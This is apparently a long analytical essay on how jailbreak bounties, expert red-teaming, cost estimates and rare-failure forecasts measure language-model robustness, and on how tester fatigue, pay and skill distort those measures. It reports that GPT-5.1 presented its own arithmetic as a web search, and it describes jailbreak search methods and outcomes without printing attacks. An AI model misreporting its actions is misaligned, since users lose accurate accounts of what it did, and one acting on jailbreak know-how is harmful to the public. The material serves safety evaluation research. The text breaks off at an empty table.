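### Five quiet days

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week and asked people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same research, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's strategy was a borderline case.

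If successes had been equally likely on every day, the chance of all four falling in the last two of the seven days would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. Participants were evidently building on their own progress, since they had to work through the levels, and Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day. Someone who estimated the risk after five days from the total hours without a success would have wrongly assumed that each hour of searching was equally likely to succeed.

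The number of hours also depends on who is counted. The 339 participants were only those who had passed at least one level, but 13,960 people tried the demo, for an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The search therefore took 3,700 hours per universal jailbreak if people who passed no level are excluded, and an estimated 10,000 or more if they are included. Anthropic used a different rule for its earlier bounty, counting people as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

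One find in the demo and none in the bounty do not show that the demo was easier to break. If the two had been equally hard to break per hour, a single find would have had a 44% chance of coming from the demo. Anthropic did give demo participants two advantages that real attackers lack. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally respond to an attack in progress.

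### Twenty-one flaws in four systems

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the discovery rate as their main measure of robustness in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count an attack as a high-risk flaw if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions and each of those answers scores at least half as well as an unprotected model's. They divide the number of these flaws by the number of queries testers sent, because some systems were tested much more than others.

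Researchers compared four ways of protecting a model. The *last-generation* system had separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, as in 2025. The *exchange* system had one classifier that read the output together with the input. In the *two-stage* system, a classifier that used little compute screened every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The *production* system replaced the first classifier with a probe, a simple formula that detects harmful content from the main model's internal activity, and combined the probe's score with the stronger classifier's.

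The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the number of flaws, using the Poisson distribution. The discovery times are the hours that successful testers reported spending.

| System | Queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | Mean of 27 hours for the 4 flaws that answered every question |
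| Exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 100 hours for the 1 flaw that answered every question |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | Mean of 33 hours for all 5 flaws |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 30 hours for the only flaw |

The discovery rate fell by 73% from the last-generation system to the production system, but the two intervals overlap over most of their length. The production system received 22% of the queries sent to the pair. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each of the 14 flaws would have had a 22% chance of being found in the production system. The chance of finding one flaw or none there, and so of seeing a fall this large by luck, would be about 15%.

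More testing could have answered the question. If testers had sent the production system 695,000 queries and kept finding flaws at the same rate, they would have found three or four. The same calculation would then have given a chance of about 1% to 2%.

Pooling the three newer systems gives a somewhat clearer result. Together they had eight flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the last-generation system. If all four systems had been equally hard to break, the last-generation system would have had 13 or more of the 21 flaws only about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that checking outputs together with inputs helped, though the grouping was chosen after the results were in. The results give no real evidence that the production system is harder to break than the other two new ones. If all three were equally hard to break, the production system would still have had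 at most one of the eight flaws about half the time.

All these calculations assume that testers found each flaw independently of the others. Cunningham and colleagues describe two broad kinds of weakness in last-generation systems, so the 13 flaws may come from far fewer failure modes. If one tester found a trick and submitted several versions of it, the intervals are too narrow.

#### Rates and hours disagree

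The exchange and two-stage systems had almost the same discovery rate, with the two-stage system very slightly ahead. The exchange system did better on discovery time. Its two flaws took an average of at least 50 hours to find, compared with 33 for the two-stage system, but that ranking depends on a single attack that took one tester 100 hours.

The production system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four, at 30 hours, but it had only one flaw, so the minimum was just the time taken to find that flaw. If flaws took 30 hours each to find on average, and the times followed an exponential distribution, the quickest of 13 finds would take a little over two hours on average. A system with many flaws will therefore usually have a shorter minimum, even if each flaw is just as hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of testing affects their other measures more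 than it affects the discovery rate.

Discovery times also leave out the hours spent by testers who failed. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one flaw, which took the person who found it 30 hours. The group's total effort per flaw was therefore nearly 60 times the reported discovery time.

#### What else changed

The researchers changed the bounty before they tested the two-stage and production systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers the old questions and their grading criteria. They raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. They also stopped deducting queries from a limited credit.

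Some of these changes would raise the rate at which testers find flaws, and others would lower it. Grading criteria help testers improve their submissions. Free queries encourage people to send more of them, which lowers the number of flaws found per query even if people find just as many per hour. New questions could raise or lower the rate, possibly by a lot. In the 2025 bounty, according to Sharma and colleagues, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

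The classifiers also guarded different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the last-generation system, Opus 4 in the exchange and two-stage systems, and Sonnet 4.5 in the production system. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this difference barely affects the comparison of the last-generation and exchange systems, because the classifier's strength matters most. That may be right, but nobody retested the last-generation system under the new rules, so the comparison has no common baseline.

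All four systems refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic, so the newer ones, unlike the 2025 prototype, did not achieve their lower rates by refusing far more requests.

#### Experts outside the bounty

Nobody in the bounty got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Four attacks got the last-generation system to answer every question, but the standard there was only at least half as much detail. If the standard had been the same and the two systems had been equally easy to break, there would have been about a 9% chance that all four successful attacks were on the last-generation system. That is slightly stronger evidence of improvement than the fall in high-risk flaws between the last-generation and production systems.

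Yet Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found some universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The low discovery rate in the bounty did not extend to these better-equipped attackers.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute has its own experts attack leading models and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than 7 hours in the newer one, about 40 times as long.

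The 10 minutes were spent finding and applying an attack that was already public, whereas the expert testing the newer model had to invent one. The increase in search time therefore reflects both the blocking of a known attack and the difficulty of finding a new one. Suppose that a model has three weaknesses, which an expert would find after 10 minutes, 7 hours and 8 hours. Fixing the first increases the search time 42-fold, while fixing the second adds only an hour. Search time depends on the easiest remaining weakness, so two repairs that took the developer equal work can increase it by very different amounts.

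Two searches are also too few to estimate the size of the change precisely. If each time came from a single search, and search times varied like the gaps between random events, two equally strong models would produce a ratio of 40 or more only about 2% of the time. So the newer model was probably harder to break, but the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from just above 1 to about 1,600. Experts' times may vary less than this, especially when the attack is already public. Repeated searches by several experts would show how much less.

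The result also applies to a narrow target. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies said that the team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. An evaluator who tested only biology would see great progress in a model that others could still jailbreak in minutes on other topics. Among recent models from different companies, the time needed for a jailbreak ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Models with downloadable weights are weaker still, because attackers can remove the safeguards.

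Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so its times at least avoid the problem of unsuccessful searches.

#### Better safeguards or better models?

Longer searches do not show that models have become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The comparison used attack success rates rather than search times, but Davies drew the same conclusion about search times. He attributed the 40-fold increase to companies' investment in classifiers and safety training, because more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. This fits the 2022 results,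 in which larger models were harder to attack only if they had been trained with RLHF.

Much of the investment in safeguards goes into protection around the model. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the attacks from their bounty on several versions of their system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Testers had written these attacks to get past classifiers, so the sample may understate what safety training does against cruder attempts. Still, the classifiers provided nearly all the extra resistance without changing the main model, so turning them off would remove the search time they had added.

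### The price of a way in

Search time can also be expressed as money. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Because those searches ended before finding one, that figure is only a lower bound, and the two models cannot be ranked against each other.

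Testing all the models at once removes one difficulty in comparing bounties from different years, since every model faces the same attacks, but it doesn't settle how to calculate the cost of a jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper on the method, reports the average cost per universal jailbreak, which is the total spent on a model in one domain divided by the number found. It also warns that many of these may be minor variants of one jailbreak. Suppose that testers spend $1,000 on each of two models. They find 100 variants of the same jailbreak in one, at an average of $10 each, and two unrelated jailbreaks in the other, at $500 each. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so if the testers spent $900 before finding any of the 100 variants, the model with the lower average cost might be the more expensive one to break. The researchers therefore also estimate the cost of finding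 a single jailbreak.

The automated judge can also miss successful attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it missed 21 of the 85 answers that human reviewers had labelled as successful attacks, or about a quarter. For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the reviewers found no successes in the samples they read, so they could not calculate how often the judge misses one. Stronger safeguards leave fewer successful attacks to check the judge against, which makes it harder to confirm that testers would have recognised a breach.

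Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more models, but it measures the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. For chemical misuse, that chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. Gray Swan, a security company, takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions, so the tracker shows how well a model resists methods that people have already found. A developer could lower these rates by blocking the known methods, while an expert could still find a new one as quickly as before.

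The measurements of hours, queries and dollars support only the claim that some safeguards have made it harder for a particular group of attackers to find a universal jailbreak in a particular domain. That is still useful. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than the 7 hours its expert took, and many people who might misuse a model would presumably give up well before then. But a well-funded group would keep going, since it could easily afford seven hours of an expert's time.

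Also, only the first attacker has to do the long search. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the next attacker can use it in minutes, as the institute's expert did with the older of the two models. How long the safeguards keep slowing attackers down therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks the attack, which none of these searches measured.

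## Does a model that is harder to break also fail less in ordinary use?

Most people who use a language model are not trying to break it, so making jailbreaks harder to find may not help them. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, timed how long people took to make a system fail and measured how often the same system failed on text that nobody had written to fool it.

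In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had one language model read three sentences of fan fiction and propose a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, had to block any proposed sentence that introduced a new injury, and the system failed if such a sentence got through. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a future AI system might cause, and the researchers chose them because non-experts can easily recognise them. They hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never failed.

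They gave the classifier a very strict cut-off. It blocked any sentence it rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little harm, because the first model could generate another sentence, and readers liked the filtered sentences about as much as the unfiltered ones.

### Three rounds of attack

The first classifier, the baseline, trained on about 166,000 story excerpts that people had labelled. The researchers then attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

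1. Contractors wrote injurious excerpts by hand and watched the classifier's score as they tried to lower it. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and people labelled the paraphrases that got past the classifier. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote injurious excerpts with a search tool, which highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904.

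Each time, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts, so that all four classifiers trained on the same amount of data.

Contractors then spent 14 days attacking the four classifiers with the tool. Each day the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without telling them which one. Contractors clocked in and out, and the website clocked them out after five idle minutes. Other people checked each success. The researchers divided the total time spent on each classifier by its number of confirmed successes. Unlike the discovery times in some jailbreak bounties, this average time per success includes time that produced no success.

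In a smaller experiment, contractors also attacked the first and last classifiers without the tool. The table gives the average minutes per success, with 95% intervals.

| | Baseline | After three rounds | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) | 2.2 times as long |
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) | 2 times as long |
| Effect of the tool | 35% less time | 41% less time | |

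Training roughly doubled the time contractors took to find a failure, and the tool nearly halved it, so the tool affected the time almost as much as training did. If contractors had attacked the baseline by hand and the final classifier with the tool, the time would have risen only from 20 minutes to 26. If they had used the tool only on the baseline, the time would have more than tripled, from 13 minutes to 44.

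These figures are minutes per success, not per new failure mode. Redwood Research's later *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that many contractors found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly. The time needed to find a new tactic could have changed by a quite different factor.

### Two misses before, two misses after

For the other half of the comparison, the researchers collected 100,033 new excerpts without looking for difficult ones. People judged 2,447 of them injurious. The baseline and final classifiers each missed two of these, including one that both missed.

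The longer version of the paper, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), estimates that the whole system would let an injury through in 3.0 of every 100,000 sentences with the baseline (95% interval 0 to 7.0) and 2.2 with the final classifier (95% interval 0 to 5.6).

With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a large improvement. The researchers would have needed about 45 misses by the baseline to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the miss rate, using a separate sample for each classifier. At the observed rate, that would have meant labelling about 2.3 million excerpts per classifier. Ziegler and colleagues proposed measuring how long it takes to find a failure instead, because very low failure rates are so hard to measure.

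There was also little left to improve. About 2.4% of the sentences were injurious without a filter, and the baseline classifier had already cut that roughly 800-fold before anyone attacked it. Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the lack of a measurable gain on ordinary text was "not that surprising" in hindsight. The model that Wallace and colleagues retrained did improve on an independent test, but that test used the same ten passages as the attacks. Redwood's attack examples, by contrast, looked very different from ordinary fan fiction.

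### What the researchers concluded later

Redwood later wrote that its original announcement had been too positive. After publishing the paper, one of the researchers used the tool to write an example with a severe and unmistakable injury, and the classifier assigned it only a 0.10% probability of being injurious. Finding the example took about 40 minutes.

Most of the contractors' examples were much milder and only hinted at an injury. The researchers attributed this to their own instructions, which led to borderline cases by asking contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. The 26 minutes was therefore mostly the time it took to find a borderline failure. Nobody timed a search for severe failures in the baseline, so it is unclear whether training had made those any harder to find.

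A labelling mistake may also have hidden some of the improvement. Because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, the people checking the final attacks could not answer "unsure", and many borderline examples counted as successes. The examples that fooled the final classifier seemed milder to the researchers than those that fooled the baseline, so counting only clear injuries might have increased the time needed to fool the final classifier by more than it did for the baseline.

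The researchers also have the opposite doubt. They suspect that much of the gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of their attacks, without necessarily becoming safer elsewhere. A quick follow-up showed that this learning was shallow. With a cut-off of 50% instead of 0.2%, the classifier let through more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted examples, although most of them were injurious. Training had apparently raised the scores of such examples just enough to exceed the very strict 0.2% cut-off.

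The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had got past earlier versions, and the attacks that got past it worked nearly as well on those versions. This suggests that retraining removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. But all these attacks came from the same contractors and tool, so the telltale-signs explanation also fits the result.

Redwood Research left open whether this kind of training can work. The models were small, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool. More frequent updates might have forced contractors to give up their favourite tactics.

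### Difficulty and frequency

A failure can be easy or hard for testers to find, and common or rare in use, and all four combinations occur:

| | Common in ordinary use | Rare in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | Injuries in Redwood's stories without a filter: about one sentence in 40 | Injuries that got past the baseline classifier: 13 minutes with the tool, but about 3 in 100,000 sentences |
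| Hard to find | "Calculator hacking" by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | The universal jailbreak that took the UK AI Security Institute's expert more than 7 hours |

The least intuitive case is calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browsing tool to do sums and presented this to users as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the GPT-5 releases that the company studied. Narrow tests might never reveal it, because they look for failures that someone has already thought of. But when OpenAI gave the model prompts from a public collection of chats, the behaviour appeared about as often as it had in real use.

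A little arithmetic shows how far the two measures can separate. Let *sᵢ* be the chance that a tester's attempt triggers the *i*th failure mode, and *uᵢ* the chance that an ordinary use does. If no attempt triggers two modes at once, testers need 1/Σ*sᵢ* attempts on average to find a failure, and the failure rate in use is Σ*uᵢ*. Now take a model with two modes:

- The first arises in one tester's attempt in 10, but in only one use in a million.
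- The second arises once in 1,000 in both.

Repairing the first flaw raises the average number of attempts needed to find a failure from about 10 to 1,000, but users see just 0.1% fewer failures. Repairing the second reduces the failures users see by 99.9%, though finding one on purpose still takes about 10 attempts.

### Do hard tests predict ordinary failures?

OpenAI has compared test results with ordinary use for much newer models. Before a release, it measures how often the model fails on "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared these results with what happened in ChatGPT after several GPT-5 releases. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Results on the challenging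 prompts had correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, which is about as many as guessing would get right.

With only thirteen cases, a test that was right 75% of the time in the long run would still get seven or fewer right about 8% of the time. The prompts were also a fixed set, so the result concerns the failure rate on hard questions, not how long people take to find new failures. Even so, it is a direct reason not to assume that a model that does better under pressure will also do better in ordinary use.

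Williams and colleagues tested an alternative, which was to replay recent ordinary conversations. They removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write another. This method predicted the direction of change in 12 of the same 13 cases.

Replay predicted exact rates less well. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but one for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The researchers expected calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and it occurred in 35.2. They attribute this mainly to differences between the replay and the real product. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model was at least as accurate overall as using replay. Replay also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still relies on red teaming for rarer failures.

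### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer another way to estimate how common rare failures are. A language model's answers vary from one try to the next, so even a request that it has just refused may have a small chance of succeeding. They call this chance the *elicitation probability*, *p*. Their method has four steps:

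1. Take a sample of the requests that the model will receive, and measure *p* for each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of requests that score at least *ψ*.
4. Extend the line. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one request in *n* should reach.

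For example, suppose that one request in 100 has a *p* of at least 0.06%, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 1.1%. The scores are −2 and −1.5, so the score rises by 0.5 each time requests become ten times rarer. One request in 100,000 should then reach −0.5, a *p* of about 19%. At the same rate, *p* passes 50% at about one request in 5.4 million. A developer could make this forecast from 1,000 requests without seeing a single failure.

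Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 requests to predict the highest *p* among 90,000 requests, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Their forecasts of how many requests would exceed a given *p* were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was typically wrong by a factor of more than 2,000.

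The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that future requests resemble the sample. Attackers who change tactics break the second assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test that case. To save computing time, they also mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured *p* for harmful answers in general with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then correct for the change when they count the answers. For example, an answer that the altered model is 100 times as likely to write counts as one hundredth of an answer. The method requires access to the model's weights.

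Their results show how much a single try can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when asked 10,000 times. Rewording a request could also change *p* by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split 25 versions of each request at random, so the sample contained another version of nearly every "unseen" request. Requests from real users would be less likely to match the sample so closely.

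In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't need a model's weights. With as few as 200 tests, they estimated the probability that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would use extreme amounts of computing resources. But that probability applies to prompts the method generates, and ordinary users may write very different ones.

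In the most direct test of the forecasting method so far, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*) took real chat messages that a public dataset marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They fitted the line to samples of 44 messages, far fewer than Jones and colleagues had used. For each of the eleven models, the forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the predicted one.

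One possible cause is that the sample lacks a rare kind of message, which a curve fitted to the other messages cannot reveal. Larger samples can help. For one of the eleven models, forecasts of a similar score based on 5,000 messages were slightly too high on average.

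## How much of a fall comes from the testers and their tools?

Testers get tired, bored or more skilled, and some leave. Each of these changes can alter the rate at which they find failures, even if the model stays the same. Wallace and colleagues could rule out most of these changes as causes because one of their groups attacked a frozen model, but few other projects have had such a control.

### Missing what is rare

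People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task that resembled screening X-rayed luggage. The first two columns of the table give their results, and the other two apply them to 1,000 pictures.

| Pictures with a target | Targets missed | Targets in 1,000 pictures | Targets noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 465 |
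| 10% | 16% | 100 | 84 |
| About 1% | 30% | 10 | 7 |

Suppose that people who review a model's answers overlook a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. If the developer cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1%, the number of failures that reviewers notice could fall twelvefold rather than tenfold, and the model would seem to have improved more than it has.

The exaggeration is modest in this range, but it may be much larger for very rare failures. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers behaved like these players, a failure mode that dropped from 1.2% of answers to 0.12% would seem to have become 34 times rarer, when it had actually become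 ten times rarer.

Trained professionals show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in daily work than in the set where half the cases had cancer.

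*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but they could tell targets from other items about as well as when targets were common. A reduced ability to recognize rare targets therefore does not seem to explain why people miss them. Reluctance increased more when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, perhaps because a long run of correct "no" answers taught them to expect another. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases, so the published results may overstate the effect.

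Without feedback, people can make the opposite mistake. In some experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. When one category became rare and nobody told them whether they were right, they began to put items in it that they would earlier have left out. Testers whose standards drifted like this would report milder and milder failures, so the discovery rate would stay steady even as the model improved.

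A developer can check for both mistakes by mixing answers from an earlier round into the current batch. If reviewers now accept answers they once marked as failures, they have become more reluctant to call an answer a failure, and if they reject answers they once accepted, their idea of a failure has widened.

The effect matters most when a person has to notice the failure, such as a false claim in the middle of a long answer or a harmful step in an AI agent's log. In two projects described below, only about 2% of testers' attempts succeeded, which is rare enough for the effect to occur, but software immediately showed the testers whether each attempt had worked.

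Researchers have had little success making people better at finding rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes one group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports some success from scattering known targets through the task and following them with feedback, but the benefit depended on how often people saw that kind of target. Planting known failures among a model's answers might therefore keep reviewers alert mainly to failures like the planted ones.

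### Tiredness and strain

Attention also fades during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to experiments Mackworth published in 1948, in which people watching for brief, occasional signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to concentrate made no difference. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline usually occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, half of it in the first 15. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though researchers still disagree about its cause.

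Boredom may link this decline to people's tendency to miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and in 50% for others. The researchers often interrupted to ask whether people had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

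This does not necessarily contradict the finding that people become reluctant to report rare targets. Someone whose mind has wandered reports fewer real targets and raises fewer false alarms. Klein and Feltmate point out that such lapses are hard to distinguish from greater caution combined with poorer detection.

If testers tire, their discovery rate should fall during a working session and recover after a break. A break would not restore a rate that fell because few undiscovered failures remained. A developer can therefore check for tiredness by plotting new finds against the time since each tester's last break. Tiredness distorts a comparison between two models only if the working conditions differ, for example if everyone attacks the old model in the morning and the new one in the afternoon. Longer sessions on one model could have the same effect, and testers may well work longer when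 failures are harder to find.

Nobody seems to have measured how the number of failures AI red-teamers find per hour changes over a session or several weeks. The laboratory results may not apply to red-teaming, because red-teamers decide what to try next, whereas the people in these experiments waited for a signal to appear.

Red teaming can also be distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares it with content moderation, the review of harmful posts, but points out that red-teamers also have to act as malicious users. Some red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. The paper cites a survey of 188 content moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress, and those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. However, the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study felt positive about their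 task.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. There is also no direct evidence that strained testers find fewer failures. If they do, perhaps because they avoid certain subjects or quit, discoveries should fall most for the most disturbing subjects and less for others, such as computer security. A developer could look for that pattern in records of what each tester worked on.

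### Habit and practice

A tester who keeps using a trick that works has less time to look for something new, so the discovery rate falls.

Automated searches can also become repetitive. Wei and colleagues built a system that has to keep its attacks varied. When they removed that requirement, it found 39 vulnerabilities in the same model instead of 47, so repetition reduced the discoveries by about a sixth. The number of novel attack patterns fell from 12 to 6, and the search found nothing in two of the six categories of failure. There is no comparable figure for people, but a team that logs duplicates can measure what share of its successes repeat known failure modes.

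Practice has the opposite effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1961 symposium report in which people detected more signals and raised fewer false alarms after a day's practice. Red-teamers presumably improve too, as they learn which kinds of requests a model handles badly.

If testers improve, a falling discovery rate can understate the model's progress. Suppose testers become 20% more productive between two models, and the new model has 40% fewer failure modes that they can find. The discovery rate will fall by only 28%, because 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. If beginners who were 20% less productive than the original team tested the new model instead, the rate would fall by 52%.

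A trial with both experienced and new testers can help to separate the effects of habit from those of practice. If newcomers quickly find failures in a model that the experienced team has stopped making progress on, the team had run out of ideas while there were still failures to find. If the experienced testers do better on a model that neither group has seen, practice has probably made them more skilful, unless they were better testers to begin with.

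### A few prolific testers

A small number of people can account for a large share of the attempts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied Crucible, a public website where people practise attacking AI systems. Over 400 days, 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts on 30 language-model challenges. Half of the people made 18 attempts or fewer, but the average was 128, and one person made 37,698, nearly 18% of the total. About 41% of the people never solved a challenge.

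The average tester's results are a poor measure of how hard a model is to break. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that in open competitions most attacks may come from inexperienced people or people who submit attempts repeatedly. Averaging over all testers can then make a model look safer than it is against a skilled attacker.

The same imbalance makes the count sensitive to turnover. Suppose one member of a team of ten finds ten new failure modes a week and the others find one each, for a total of 19. If an ordinary tester replaces the most productive one, the total drops to ten, a fall of 47%. The median would still be one a week, a sign that little else had changed. Comparing results from the same people on both models avoids the effect of turnover, but not the effect of practice.

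### What testers are paid for

Testers who are paid only for finds have reason to leave when finds become scarce, as bounty hunters do when they move to newer programmes. If each find pays $500 and testers could earn $25 an hour elsewhere, they would earn more by leaving once a find takes more than 20 hours on average.

When testers leave, weekly finds drop partly because fewer people are searching, as in bug bounties. But finds per hour may hardly change even if the search has become much harder for those who left, because the people who stay are those who still find something at least once every 20 hours or so. To detect this, a developer needs to know how many hours each person worked, including those who left without finding anything.

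There is little direct evidence on how pay affects AI testers. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. It randomly assigned crowdworkers to different working conditions while keeping the target, a question-answering model, the same. The workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote questions about it and marked the answers in the text.

Workers who simply wrote questions fooled the model with 0.63% of them. Another group tried to fool a model and earned a bonus for each question that fooled it and passed a check by other people. They fooled it with 1.86% of their questions, about three times the first group's rate. The researchers introduced the model and the bonus together, so the experiment does not show how much the bonus contributed.

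Pay can also direct people's attention. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards made people less likely to miss rare targets in a laboratory task, although how often a target appeared mattered more than how much it paid. Larger bounties for unusual failures might have a similar effect, so changing the bounties could change the mix of failures people find even if the model stayed the same.

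Prizes also affect when people report. A tester who expects a larger reward next month may hold a find back, and a deadline may prompt people to report finds they made weeks earlier. The curve then dips and jumps even if the search was steady. It is unclear how often this happens with AI models. A developer who hosts the model under test can find out by comparing when an attack first worked with when the tester reported it.

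Some people join a programme for reasons other than finding failures, such as free access to a model or a chance to practise. If their hours and queries count as effort, the discovery rate falls as more of them join. In its first jailbreak bounty, Anthropic counted people as active only after a minimum number of queries and blocked attempts, which presumably excluded some of them.

### Writing assistants

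Bartolo and colleagues also gave some workers a writing assistant, a language model that suggested questions. Workers could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. The table compares the two groups that had no assistant with groups that used two of its most effective versions. Both versions were trained on questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and both first offered the suggestions on which the target model did worst.

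| Working conditions | Median time per question | Fooling rate | Time per verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
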